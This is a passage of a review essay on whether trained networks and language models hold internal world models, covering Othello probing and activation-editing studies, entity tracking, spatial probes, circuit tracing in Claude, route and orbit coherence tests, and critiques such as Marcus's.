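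Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) distinguish remembering which environment an agent is in from modelling that environment in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. Suppose a robot must turn left at a junction in one building and right at an identical junction in another, and it can't see which building it is in. Its memory must differ between the two buildings, but a single bit is enough for that. Recovering how each building works requires further assumptions, including that the memory is good enough to estimate the value of extra goals that each test one step of the environment.

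An agent with a single goal also needs much less than a full model. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much we learn about an unknown environment from a policy that is optimal for one reward function. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, the policy gives us n log m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a complete description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form the information takes inside the agent.

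### What an imperfect network needs

No large language model predicts text perfectly, so theorems about optimal predictors apply to it only approximately, and a predictor slightly worse than the optimum can use a very different method. For example, always giving a 40% chance of a smudge on the printer's third page has an average loss of 0.673. Tracking the belief state lowers the loss to 0.613, the minimum. A two-row table that gives 58% after a smudged page and 28% after a clean one has a loss of 0.628. The table achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement without distinguishing the printer's condition from the last page it printed.

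A lower loss would rule out the two-row table, but a table covering the last few pages would come even closer, because older pages matter less and less. A low loss is therefore much better evidence of an internal model when the data contains long-range dependencies that short tables would miss.

Agents face a similar problem with long tasks. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that a less than optimal agent with a fixed response to each state and goal will exceed any limit on its failure rate once the goals are deep enough. Small shortfalls can multiply. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance of managing one step would have only about 37% of the best chance of managing it 100 times in a row. So an imperfect agent of this kind can't meet the assumptions of Richens and colleagues at every depth, although it may meet them up to a certain depth.

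Lu and colleagues respond by checking one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 cells, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed the check. It often got stuck in loops when its task involved a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. This suggests that an agent can have an accurate model of some parts of its world and a poor model of others. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that are good at a limited set of tasks.

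However, the check requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so we can't use it to learn what an agent knows about an unfamiliar world. Lu and colleagues also built the agent to plan with a model learned from experience. Their experiment shows that the check can find the accurate parts of a model, but not whether an agent without a built-in model would develop one.

An agent's behaviour can also mislead us about its model if we assume the agent is competent. If a robot keeps pushing a locked door, we could explain this by supposing it has a model in which the door usually opens. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly, we can always construct a model of the world that makes its behaviour look good but gets at least one transition wrong.

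Even if we avoid all these problems and recover an accurate model from an agent's choices, this doesn't show that the agent uses one. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A table listing the best move for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. Blockhead would contain a world model by this definition, while Li and colleagues would say it might not.

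Richens and colleagues add that a capable agent's activations must encode the model, because its choices depend on those activations. This is true only of the activations from many runs combined. When the robot decides about k = 3, its activations need to contain only its answer to that one bet. The 30% figure comes from comparing its answers for different values of k. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe could find the probability in the activations from any single run.

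We could also make the opposite mistake and infer from an agent's poor choices that its model is poor. The agent might have an excellent model, which a probe could find, but plan badly with it.

Researchers could find out which kind of robot they have by changing its activations. If the robot bases all its decisions on one stored estimate of how often the door opens, raising that estimate should change its bets for several values of k, and perhaps also its choice of route through the building. If it looks up its answers in a table, changing one entry should change only one answer. Richens and colleagues object that such tests risk circular reasoning, because expecting the agent to adapt to the change already assumes that it has a causal model. But researchers can make the change without assuming that the agent will adapt, and check whether its other decisions change too.

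## Do trained networks contain internal models and use them?

Researchers who test an internal model by changing activations need to know what the network should represent and how its output should change. Both are usually hard to specify for ordinary text but much easier for board games, because a short program can work out the position after any list of moves, and the rules determine which moves would become legal if one piece changed colour. Much of the clearest evidence about internal models therefore comes from small networks trained only on games.

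### A network that reads Othello moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with discs on the four central squares, which leaves 60 squares to play on.

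The network had one token for each of those 60 squares. It received no picture of the board, no rules, and no information that C4 is next to C5. The researchers trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. On games it hadn't seen, the first copy's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The championship copy's rate was 5.17%.

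Memorising whole games can't explain this. The team trained another copy of the network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. In games it hadn't seen, this copy's top choice was illegal only 0.02% of the time. But the network might have used rough rules about which squares tend to follow which, without representing the board.

If Black opens with C5, the move traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6. C6 is legal only because D5 has changed colour, but the token for D5 does not appear in the list of moves. A network with an internal model of the board would represent D5 as black.

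### Training a probe

To look for such a model, Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran the network on many games and saved its activations after each move, 512 numbers at each layer. An ordinary program supplied the true board. For each square, the team trained a probe to estimate, from a layer's 512 numbers, the probabilities that the square was black, white or empty. Training changed only the probe's weights, and the team tested the probe on positions it hadn't trained on.

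Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, while a small neural network probe got only 1.7% wrong at its best layer. Hewitt and Liang had shown that a probe of this kind can memorise nonsense labels. But the same probe got 26.2% of the squares wrong when applied to an untrained network that had received the same moves, so it couldn't simply work out the board for itself.

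The linear probes turned out to have the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, asked their probes whether each disc belonged to the current player or to the opponent, and a linear probe then got only 0.4% of the squares wrong. To see why this makes such a difference, let m be 1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let s be 1 if the current player is Black and −1 if it is White. Then

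colour = m × s

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can't do this multiplication even if the activations contain both m and s.

| Probe | Labels | Error, trained network | Error, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 27.6% |
| Small neural network | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 26.2% |
| Linear | Current player's, opponent's, empty | 0.4% | 65.6% |

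The last figure for an untrained network is about the same as picking one of three labels at random, so it's a weak comparison. A better comparison is to guess the most common colour of each square at that point in the game. This guess is wrong about 38% of the time, and the trained network still does far better.

The input easily shows which squares are occupied, since a square is occupied if its token is in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the first layer's attention is enough to tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. The colour of the pieces is the real test of an internal model, because it depends on every capture so far and isn't a linear function of the moves.

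### Flipping one square

These results show that the network contains a representation of the board but not that it uses it. To find out, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported a different colour for one square. They calculated how the probe's loss L on the desired board would change with each activation x, and moved the activations in the direction that lowered it:

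x′ = x − α × ∂L/∂x

Here α sets the size of each step. They repeated the change at several layers so that later ones couldn't undo it.

In the example above, turning D5 back to white should make C6 illegal and make B5, D3 and F5 legal, while C4 and E6 stay legal. That leaves five legal moves. The test compares them with the network's five most probable moves and counts the illegal moves among the network's five and the legal moves missing from them.

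Over 1,000 cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, while the original network's predictions averaged 2.68 when scored against the edited boards. Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.12 is about six wrong moves per hundred cases. The edit worked at least as well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The edited board in the example is of this kind, since Black's first move always flips a disc. The network can't have learned the right moves for such boards by associating them with positions from its training games.

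With the better labels, Nanda and colleagues needed only to add a multiple of the probe's own weights to the activations:

x′ = x + α × v

where v is the direction for "current player's", "opponent's" or "empty" on the chosen square. Flipping a disc this way led to 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. Removing a disc led to 0.02 errors, against 2.73.

This is strong evidence that the network uses its internal board. But Nanda and colleagues also found that late in the game it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that it has other methods too. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used their edits to measure how much each square affects a chosen move. In the copy trained on random games, nearly all the effect came from the discs that made the move legal. In the copy trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as we would expect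 for moves that people chose in order to win.

The network's representation of the board isn't obviously a simulation, however. Nanda and colleagues found that the activations also record which discs the latest move flipped, and that editing this record changes the predictions. But a transformer with eight layers can't compute each board from the previous one 60 times in a row, so it has to work out the position in some more parallel way. Neither study showed the network representing the board that would result from a move not yet played. On Andreas's scale, the representation is a map that the network keeps up to date, and it falls short of an orrery.

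### Do other networks learn the board?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same Othello data, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion weights. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. After training on only 2,000 games, they did so between 34% and 77% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the networks worse at Othello. For example, GPT-2 made illegal moves in 13.6% of championship positions with this earlier training and in 5.6% without it.

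Yuan and Søgaard then compared the networks with each other instead of using probes. They looked for a linear transformation that would turn one network's activations into another's, and measured how closely the results matched. The average similarity for different pairs ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier studies provided.

This seems wrong, because two networks could match closely if both keep a record of the moves, even if neither represents the colour of any disc. The networks in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time on random games. The comparison also involved no intervention, so it can't show that a network uses what it represents. The study's clearest result is that many designs can learn to play legal moves.

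Li, Hopkins and colleagues took their approach from Toshniwal and colleagues, who trained a network on records of chess games in 2021. The network learned to make legal moves and behaved as if it tracked the board, but Toshniwal and colleagues didn't examine its activations. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) cite Karvonen's 2024 study of chess-playing networks as evidence that such representations also occur outside Othello.

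### Several sets of rules in one network

A general-purpose language model has to deal with many subjects, and rules that hold in one may fail in another. Chawla and colleagues studied a small version of this problem by training networks on mixtures of two games. One mixture paired ordinary Othello with a variant in which a capture flips only the two outermost trapped discs. If Black traps four white discs in a row, all four turn black in ordinary Othello but the middle two stay white in the variant, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards.

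The network appears to represent the board similarly in both games. The researchers trained one linear probe on ordinary games and another on games of the variant. They then used the ordinary probe's directions to flip discs in the network's representation while it was reading a game of the variant. This changed the predicted moves nearly as well as the variant's own directions did, whereas it should have had little effect if the network used unrelated formats for the two games. The result was similar for a more distant variant, in which trapped discs disappear.

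A third mixture combined ordinary Othello with a copy that scrambled the names of the squares, and the network learned two representations of the board that differed only by a rotation. The average cosine similarity between the probes' directions for the two games was only 0.03, but the best rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Chawla and colleagues then gave the network ordinary games and rotated its activations partway through. When they did this at any layer but the last, the network predicted almost exactly the right moves under the scrambled names.

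So the networks use one shared format for the board, up to a rotation when the tokens differ. A shared format doesn't mean that they keep only one board in mind at a time, though. Suppose the moves so far fit ordinary Othello and the first variant equally well, and that ordinary Othello allows eight next moves and the variant ten. If all legal moves are equally likely, a move that is legal in both games should get a probability of

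0.5/8 + 0.5/10 = 0.1125

A move that is legal only in ordinary Othello should get 0.0625. To get such cases right, the network needs information about both boards wherever they differ.

The network seems to keep this extra information only where it is useful. The more often the two games disagreed about a square, the more the directions for that square differed between them, and the frequency of disagreement explained 95% of the variation at the last layer. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers then affects which game's rules the network follows. On ambiguous lists, ordinary Othello's moves normally received 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in exactly one of the two games. Pushing the circuit towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing it towards the variant lowered the share to 1%. Changing a different attention head in the same layer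 had no such effect.

When ambiguity was rare, the network mostly stopped keeping both boards accurate. In the variant where trapped discs disappear, only about 19 training games out of 20 million would still have been legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. On longer move lists that were legal in both games, a probe read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. Keeping the variant's board accurate on such lists would almost never have improved a prediction.

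This is the best evidence so far that one network can contain and use several related models without storing each separately. It comes from a single experimental design, with two games at a time in equal proportions, so it's unclear how a network would organise the thousands of overlapping subjects in ordinary text.

### Beakers, keys and chests

Andreas's beaker probe, which got about 75% of the beakers right, comes from an early attempt to do the same for language. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied BART and T5, two networks trained on ordinary text. After some further training on the task, the networks read either instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids or passages from a text adventure in which a player picks up keys and opens chests.

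In the adventures, a linear probe on T5 gave a completely correct description of 96.9% of the objects and pairs of objects. Guessing the most common final state of each was right for 81.8%. The probe's accuracy came mostly from the pre-training on ordinary text. It was 94.3% for T5 without the further training, but only 81.2% for networks without the pre-training. The probe described everything in a scene correctly for only 53.8% of the adventures and 14.3% of the sets of beakers.

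The team tested whether the networks use these representations by transplanting activations from one text into another. Text A described several beakers and then said that the first was emptied. Text B described the same beakers but said that the second was emptied. The team replaced the activations for the second beaker's description in text A with those from text B. If these activations represent what is in the beaker, the network should then treat both beakers as empty, although neither text said that both were.

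The transplant mostly worked. Afterwards, 75.4% of T5's instructions made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. For BART the figure was 57.7%, up from 20.4% and 16.1%. The representation therefore affects the output, but the edit is much less reliable than in Othello. The researchers don't know whether the networks' mistakes come from errors in the representation or from how the networks use it.

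Li, Nye and Andreas describe their results as evidence of "implicit simulation". In his 2024 talk, Andreas gave a more modest account, agreeing that the networks probably store the most recent text about each object with that object, along with what the text implies. A network that does this could give the right answers without working through the events in order.

A study of more recent networks supports the more modest account. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models stories in which objects are put somewhere, removed or moved. The models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating a representation of the scene after each event.

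This method leads to characteristic mistakes. Tang and colleagues found that the models handle removal by attaching a tag that suppresses the object everywhere, not just in the place it was removed from. From this they predicted several kinds of mistake, confirmed them in the models' answers, and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag. A correct answer about where the key is now is therefore poor evidence that a model has followed the key through the story.

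*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) credits Feng and Steinhardt with showing that networks link objects to their properties using "binding IDs", vectors that are added to the words' activations and work as labels. If "box" and "key" carry the same label, the network can identify which box has the key. The results of Tang and colleagues suggest we can't assume that networks change the labels throughout the text when the key moves, though that would be the obvious method.

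### Places, dates and directions

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for facts about the world that networks had learned in training. They gave versions of Llama 2 with 7 to 70 billion weights the names of places, events and other things, and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They then looked for a linear function W that would turn the activations A into the true coordinates or dates Y, by minimising

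‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the examples. Such a probe can't show that the network uses its map to answer a question about distance. Barenholtz's comparison with word counts also suggests that much of the map may be simpler than it looks.

Llama networks also seem to represent where objects are in a described scene. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 network sentences such as "The book is to the left of the cup." Linear probes identified the stated relation almost perfectly. The researchers also checked whether directions in the activations combine as directions in space do, so that adding "above" and "right" gives "diagonally above and right".

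They do so only in a small part of the activations. The sum and the true direction were about 67° apart over the full set of activations, but only about 6° apart when the researchers kept just the three dimensions in which the relations vary most. This could be a real spatial format among many unrelated features, but the probe results aren't good evidence for one, because the sentence already contains the word "left" or "above". A better test would use a relation that follows from several sentences but isn't stated in any of them.

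The interventions have a similar weakness. Tehenan and colleagues added one of the spatial directions to the activations just before the network answered a question about where an object was. The answer changed as intended in every test for "above", "below" and "left", in 79% of tests for "right", in 62% for "in front" and in only 5% for "behind". So some of the directions affect the output, but the edit might simply make the network more likely to output "left", without changing the position of anything in an internal scene. That explanation doesn't work for Othello, where an edit to one disc changes which moves are legal elsewhere on the board. The scenes were also static, so the experiments couldn't have found a simulation.

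### From Dallas to Austin

The strongest causal evidence from a commercial chatbot comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a second network that approximates the original using 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme. They traced how these features affect each other to form a hypothesis about how the original network reaches an answer, then tested it by changing the original network's activations.

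When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers "Austin". The tracing suggested that Claude reaches this answer through Texas rather than through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Features for Dallas appeared to activate features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the network answered "Sacramento".

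This is a much better test than pushing the network directly towards the word "Sacramento", because the edit changed only the state and the network still had to find its capital. Lindsey and colleagues say the network also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so it doesn't depend entirely on the two-step route.

A network can also use arithmetic features outside the problems where researchers first find them. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, both in ordinary sums such as 36 + 59 and in some academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the network can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

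A strong intervention can show that a feature affects the output but reveal little about what the feature does at normal strength. For example, Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers raised a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, and the network began to output statements that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz cite Yetman and Williams, who argue that a feature represents something only if the network uses it in a way that helps explain the network's success. The Texas experiment comes closer to meeting this condition, because the edit leads to an answer that would be correct for the new state.

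Even so, Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are ones where it worked. The experiments show that Claude can use an intermediate fact without writing it down, but they don't show how often it does this. A chain of facts about cities and states is also not a simulation, because nothing in it changes over time.

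### Planning a rhyme

Features can represent words the network has yet to write, which comes closer to Craik's idea of trying out alternatives in advance. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line.

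These features affected the whole line as well as its last word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit "habit". The edit worked only at the line break. In 25 other poems, activating features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the network doesn't always plan or because their method misses some of the features.

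Other networks often rhyme without such a plan. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller network from Google, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The study found no evidence that it had chosen "habit" in advance, and suppressing the features for "habit" didn't change the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that larger Qwen-3 networks plan more than smaller ones on other tasks, but plan little when writing couplets. The larger ones still rhymed more than half the time, so a good rhyme doesn't show that a network planned it.

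A probe can be misleading because the information it finds may have little effect on what a network writes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 networks of more than ten sizes. In all three families, a linear probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger networks. But changing the activations there had a real effect only in Gemma-3-27B. The other networks kept using the earlier word they had to rhyme with, and the information at the line break had almost no effect on what they wrote.

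In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried about 90% of the effect from the rhyme word to the line break. Ma and Rui therefore have good evidence that this network and the others do the same task in different ways, despite similar probe results. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg meant their example of an unused floor plan to illustrate this case.

The plans in Claude and Gemma-3-27B represent something that hasn't happened yet, and none of the Othello experiments found a representation of that kind. But the plans are far from a simulation of the world, because a network can plan to write the word "rabbit" without representing what a rabbit would do if it saw a carrot.

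### Small networks and general-purpose ones

| What the network represents | Network | Can researchers read it? | Does it affect the output? | Does it work as a simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Small, trained only on games | Yes | Yes, even for impossible boards | Not shown |
| Boards under two sets of rules | Small, trained only on games | Yes, except in rare ambiguous cases | Yes | Not shown |
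| Beakers and their contents | BART and T5, with further training | Partly | Yes, but less reliably | Not shown |
| Places and dates | Llama 2 | Yes | Probes can't show this | Not shown |
| Stated directions of objects | Llama 3.2 | Yes, but the text gives them | For some directions | Not tested |
| State that contains a city | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes | Not a simulation |
| Coming rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes | A plan for the text only |
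| Coming rhyme | Other networks Ma and Rui tested | Yes | Almost none | Not shown |

Researchers have therefore shown that general-purpose language models contain particular facts and plans that affect their answers. Small networks trained on games are the only ones in which researchers have found a detailed model of a whole situation, changed any part of it, and correctly predicted nearly all the consequences. They haven't shown in either kind of network that the internal model can simulate events ahead of the text, as an orrery can show where the planets will be.

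Some of this difference comes from the tests. There is no agreed list of everything a language model should represent about a story, so researchers can't check its model of a story as completely as they can check all 64 squares of a board. The general-purpose networks in these studies are also older or smaller than the best current ones, which may have better internal models. But better answers alone wouldn't establish this, because the results for rhymes and moving objects show that a network can give the right answer without using the model a person would expect.

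## Are the internal models coherent, or collections of shortcuts?

When researchers change one disc on the Othello network's internal board, the network's moves change as the rules require. This shows that the network uses a board of some kind, but not that everything inside it is consistent. A network trained on routes through a city, for example, might contain an accurate map of some streets, rough rules for others and two incompatible records of the same junction. Researchers have looked for such inconsistencies mainly by comparing a network's answers with each other.

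### Two routes to the same junction

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two tests of a network's internal model. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. For example, if two routes through a city end at the same junction, the same turns are legal from there on. The distinction test checks whether the network allows different continuations after histories that lead to different states. If the routes end at different junctions, some series of turns is legal after one route but not the other. Both tests work for anything with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, including board games.

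Checking only whether the next move is legal can miss serious problems. Imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues turned Manhattan taxi rides into lists of directions, each giving the start, the destination and a series of compass directions through a network of 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and random walks. Nearly all the turns the transformers predicted were legal, and at least 96% of their complete routes between new pairs of places were valid. The transformer trained on shortest paths found the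 true shortest path 97% of the time.

The networks did much worse on the new tests. In the table, distinction recall is the share of real differences between two states that the network detects, and precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real. The last two columns show how many routes were still valid when the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

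| Training routes | Junction read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 74% |

The 69% figure is worse than it looks. The training routes in that row average about 38 turns, and if each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, a route of that length has about a 68% chance of having none. So a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route, whereas a driver with a map would have planned a new one.

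Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They kept the real junctions and used real streets wherever these fitted a route, adding a false street only when nothing else would work. Some streets on the resulting map left a junction in one direction but led somewhere else, and others would have needed flyovers. About 20% of the routes behind this map were invalid. When the researchers introduced random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The network's mistakes were therefore not just occasional errors in a system with a good map.

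The compression test is very strict, so some of the low scores call for caution. The researchers counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%. They sampled 30 complete continuations after one route, and the network failed if any turn in any of them fell below 1% after the other route. If each continuation had 30 turns and each turn had a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling below the threshold, the network would pass only about 41% of the time (0.999⁹⁰⁰). When the researchers compared only the next turn, the random-walk network scored 100%.

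A model might fail the compression test because it predicts well. In the routes with traffic, the streets a driver has avoided are evidence about which streets are slow, so a good predictor should expect different turns after two routes to the same junction. The detour results don't have this problem, since any legal route to the destination counted as a success.

The variety of the training routes seems to have mattered more than the size of the network. The network trained on routes with traffic performed worst with occasional detours, although it had 1.5 billion weights, the same as the random-walk network and 17 times as many as the shortest-path network.

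The same contrast appeared in Othello. One network was trained on random games, and researchers had already found and edited its internal board. It scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on both measures of distinction. A network of the same design trained on championship games scored 0% on compression. When the team replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones, the network trained on random games still completed 97% of its games legally, while the one trained on championship games completed only 5%. The same design can therefore learn a coherent model or a poor one, depending on the games it is trained on.

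Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases. Some of the inconsistency may have arisen because it wrote out its reasoning afresh each time. GPT-4 is also a very old model now.

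### Orbits without forces

Ladyman and Nefdt compared language models with early theories of the solar system, which predicted where planets would be but not the forces that move them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions also learns those forces. They simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the planets' positions at regular intervals into tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. It predicted positions almost perfectly in solar systems it hadn't seen, with an R² above 0.9999.

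They then trained the network further to output the force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the planet's mass m₁ times the star's mass m₂, divided by the square of the distance r between them. After training on the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system, the network predicted the forces at the other points badly. They also ran a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, using a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the predictions.

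| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The network's predictions probably follow no law, and the search program returned formulas because it has to return one whatever the predictions are. The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance, and each is the cosine of a number between −1 and 1, so its value always lies between 0.54 and 1. Vafa and colleagues instead describe the network as behaving as if it used a different law for each sample.

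One objection is that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so the network couldn't learn that mass from the positions. The researchers reduced this problem by supplying the true force at two points on each test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search then returned m₁/exp(r), which at least falls with distance. The task was possible, since a simple lookup method given the true masses and positions led to Newton's law in all five samples.

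Rounding may have made the forces harder to find. The team rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, spaced at about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A straight line extended from the Earth's positions in two successive weeks misses its position the following week by only about that much, and the difference is smaller for planets farther out. Half the training sequences used weekly positions, so rounding would have hidden much of gravity's effect from one step to the next in those sequences. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, set out to find the cause of the failure, which was still unclear.

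The network shows that predicting orbits very accurately doesn't require a usable law of force, because Kepler's ellipses are enough. But the experiment tests what the network can learn next from limited examples and doesn't examine its activations, so the network might still represent force in a way that the further training failed to use.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, where they trained networks to predict moves and then to output the whole board. The networks often output a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. When they learned other new tasks, the networks also tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Yet learning to predict moves clearly taught them a lot about the board. A transformer with this training could learn to tell which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4%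 for one that started from random weights.

### Many narrow rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report, examines individual units in the network trained on random games. It tentatively concludes that the network works out the board by combining many narrow rules, whereas a person would probably apply one general rule for captures after each move. The evidence didn't rule out a single algorithm operating alongside the narrow rules.

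When the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. If Black has just played A4, White moves next, so "the opponent" means Black.

| Row before Black plays A4 | What happens | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 white, D4 black | Black captures B4 and C4 | Right about all three squares |
| B4 and C4 white, D4 empty | Black captures discs on another line, and B4 and C4 stay white | Wrong about all three squares |

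In the second case, other units have to correct the mistake. The researchers found that when this rule misfires, the network settles on the right colours in later layers than usual. The rule applies only to this part of the board, not to similar rows elsewhere.

Other units detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and individual units in three of the later layers detected about 75% of them almost perfectly.

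Readers who commented on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* questioned the contrast between rules and algorithms. A fast electronic circuit for adding numbers also consists of many small checks that run at the same time, and no single part looks like an algorithm. The Othello network likewise has to work out the board largely in parallel. This is a good reply, but it works best if the checks follow a common pattern, as they do in an adding circuit. The A4 rule suggests that some of the network's checks don't follow one.

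However, a messy method can still produce a coherent board. The network trained on random games passed the compression test 98% of the time, so its many rules must together produce nearly the same result whichever order of moves led to a position. Narrow rules inside a network are evidence about how it computes its model, but we need other tests to judge how good the model is.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found narrow rules in general-purpose language models too. In Llama 3 8B, their main example, one unit becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", this unit raises the scores of all the answers in that range, so it can't pick out 158 by itself. Suppose that some other units favour answers ending in 8, and others favour answers between 130 and 160. Only 158 then gets support from all of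 them.

About 200 units (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for nearly all of the model's performance on simple arithmetic. Most of these units (91%) matched a recognisable type of rule. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy by an average of about 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. This is good causal evidence that the model uses the rules.

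This finding may not apply to every network. Llama 3 reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, whereas the method children learn at school requires separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that networks that read one digit at a time might work differently. A narrow rule can also be useful beyond arithmetic problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku used one of its rules for adding last digits when predicting the years in academic citations.

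### Marcus's objection

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models lack proper models of anything. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable, updatable representation of some set of things. A traditional chess program has one because it stores the position of every piece and updates those positions after each move. Marcus says nobody can point to where a language model stores what it has learned about a particular person, or to the procedure that updates that information. He thinks this lack of world models explains why language models invent facts and make illegal chess moves.

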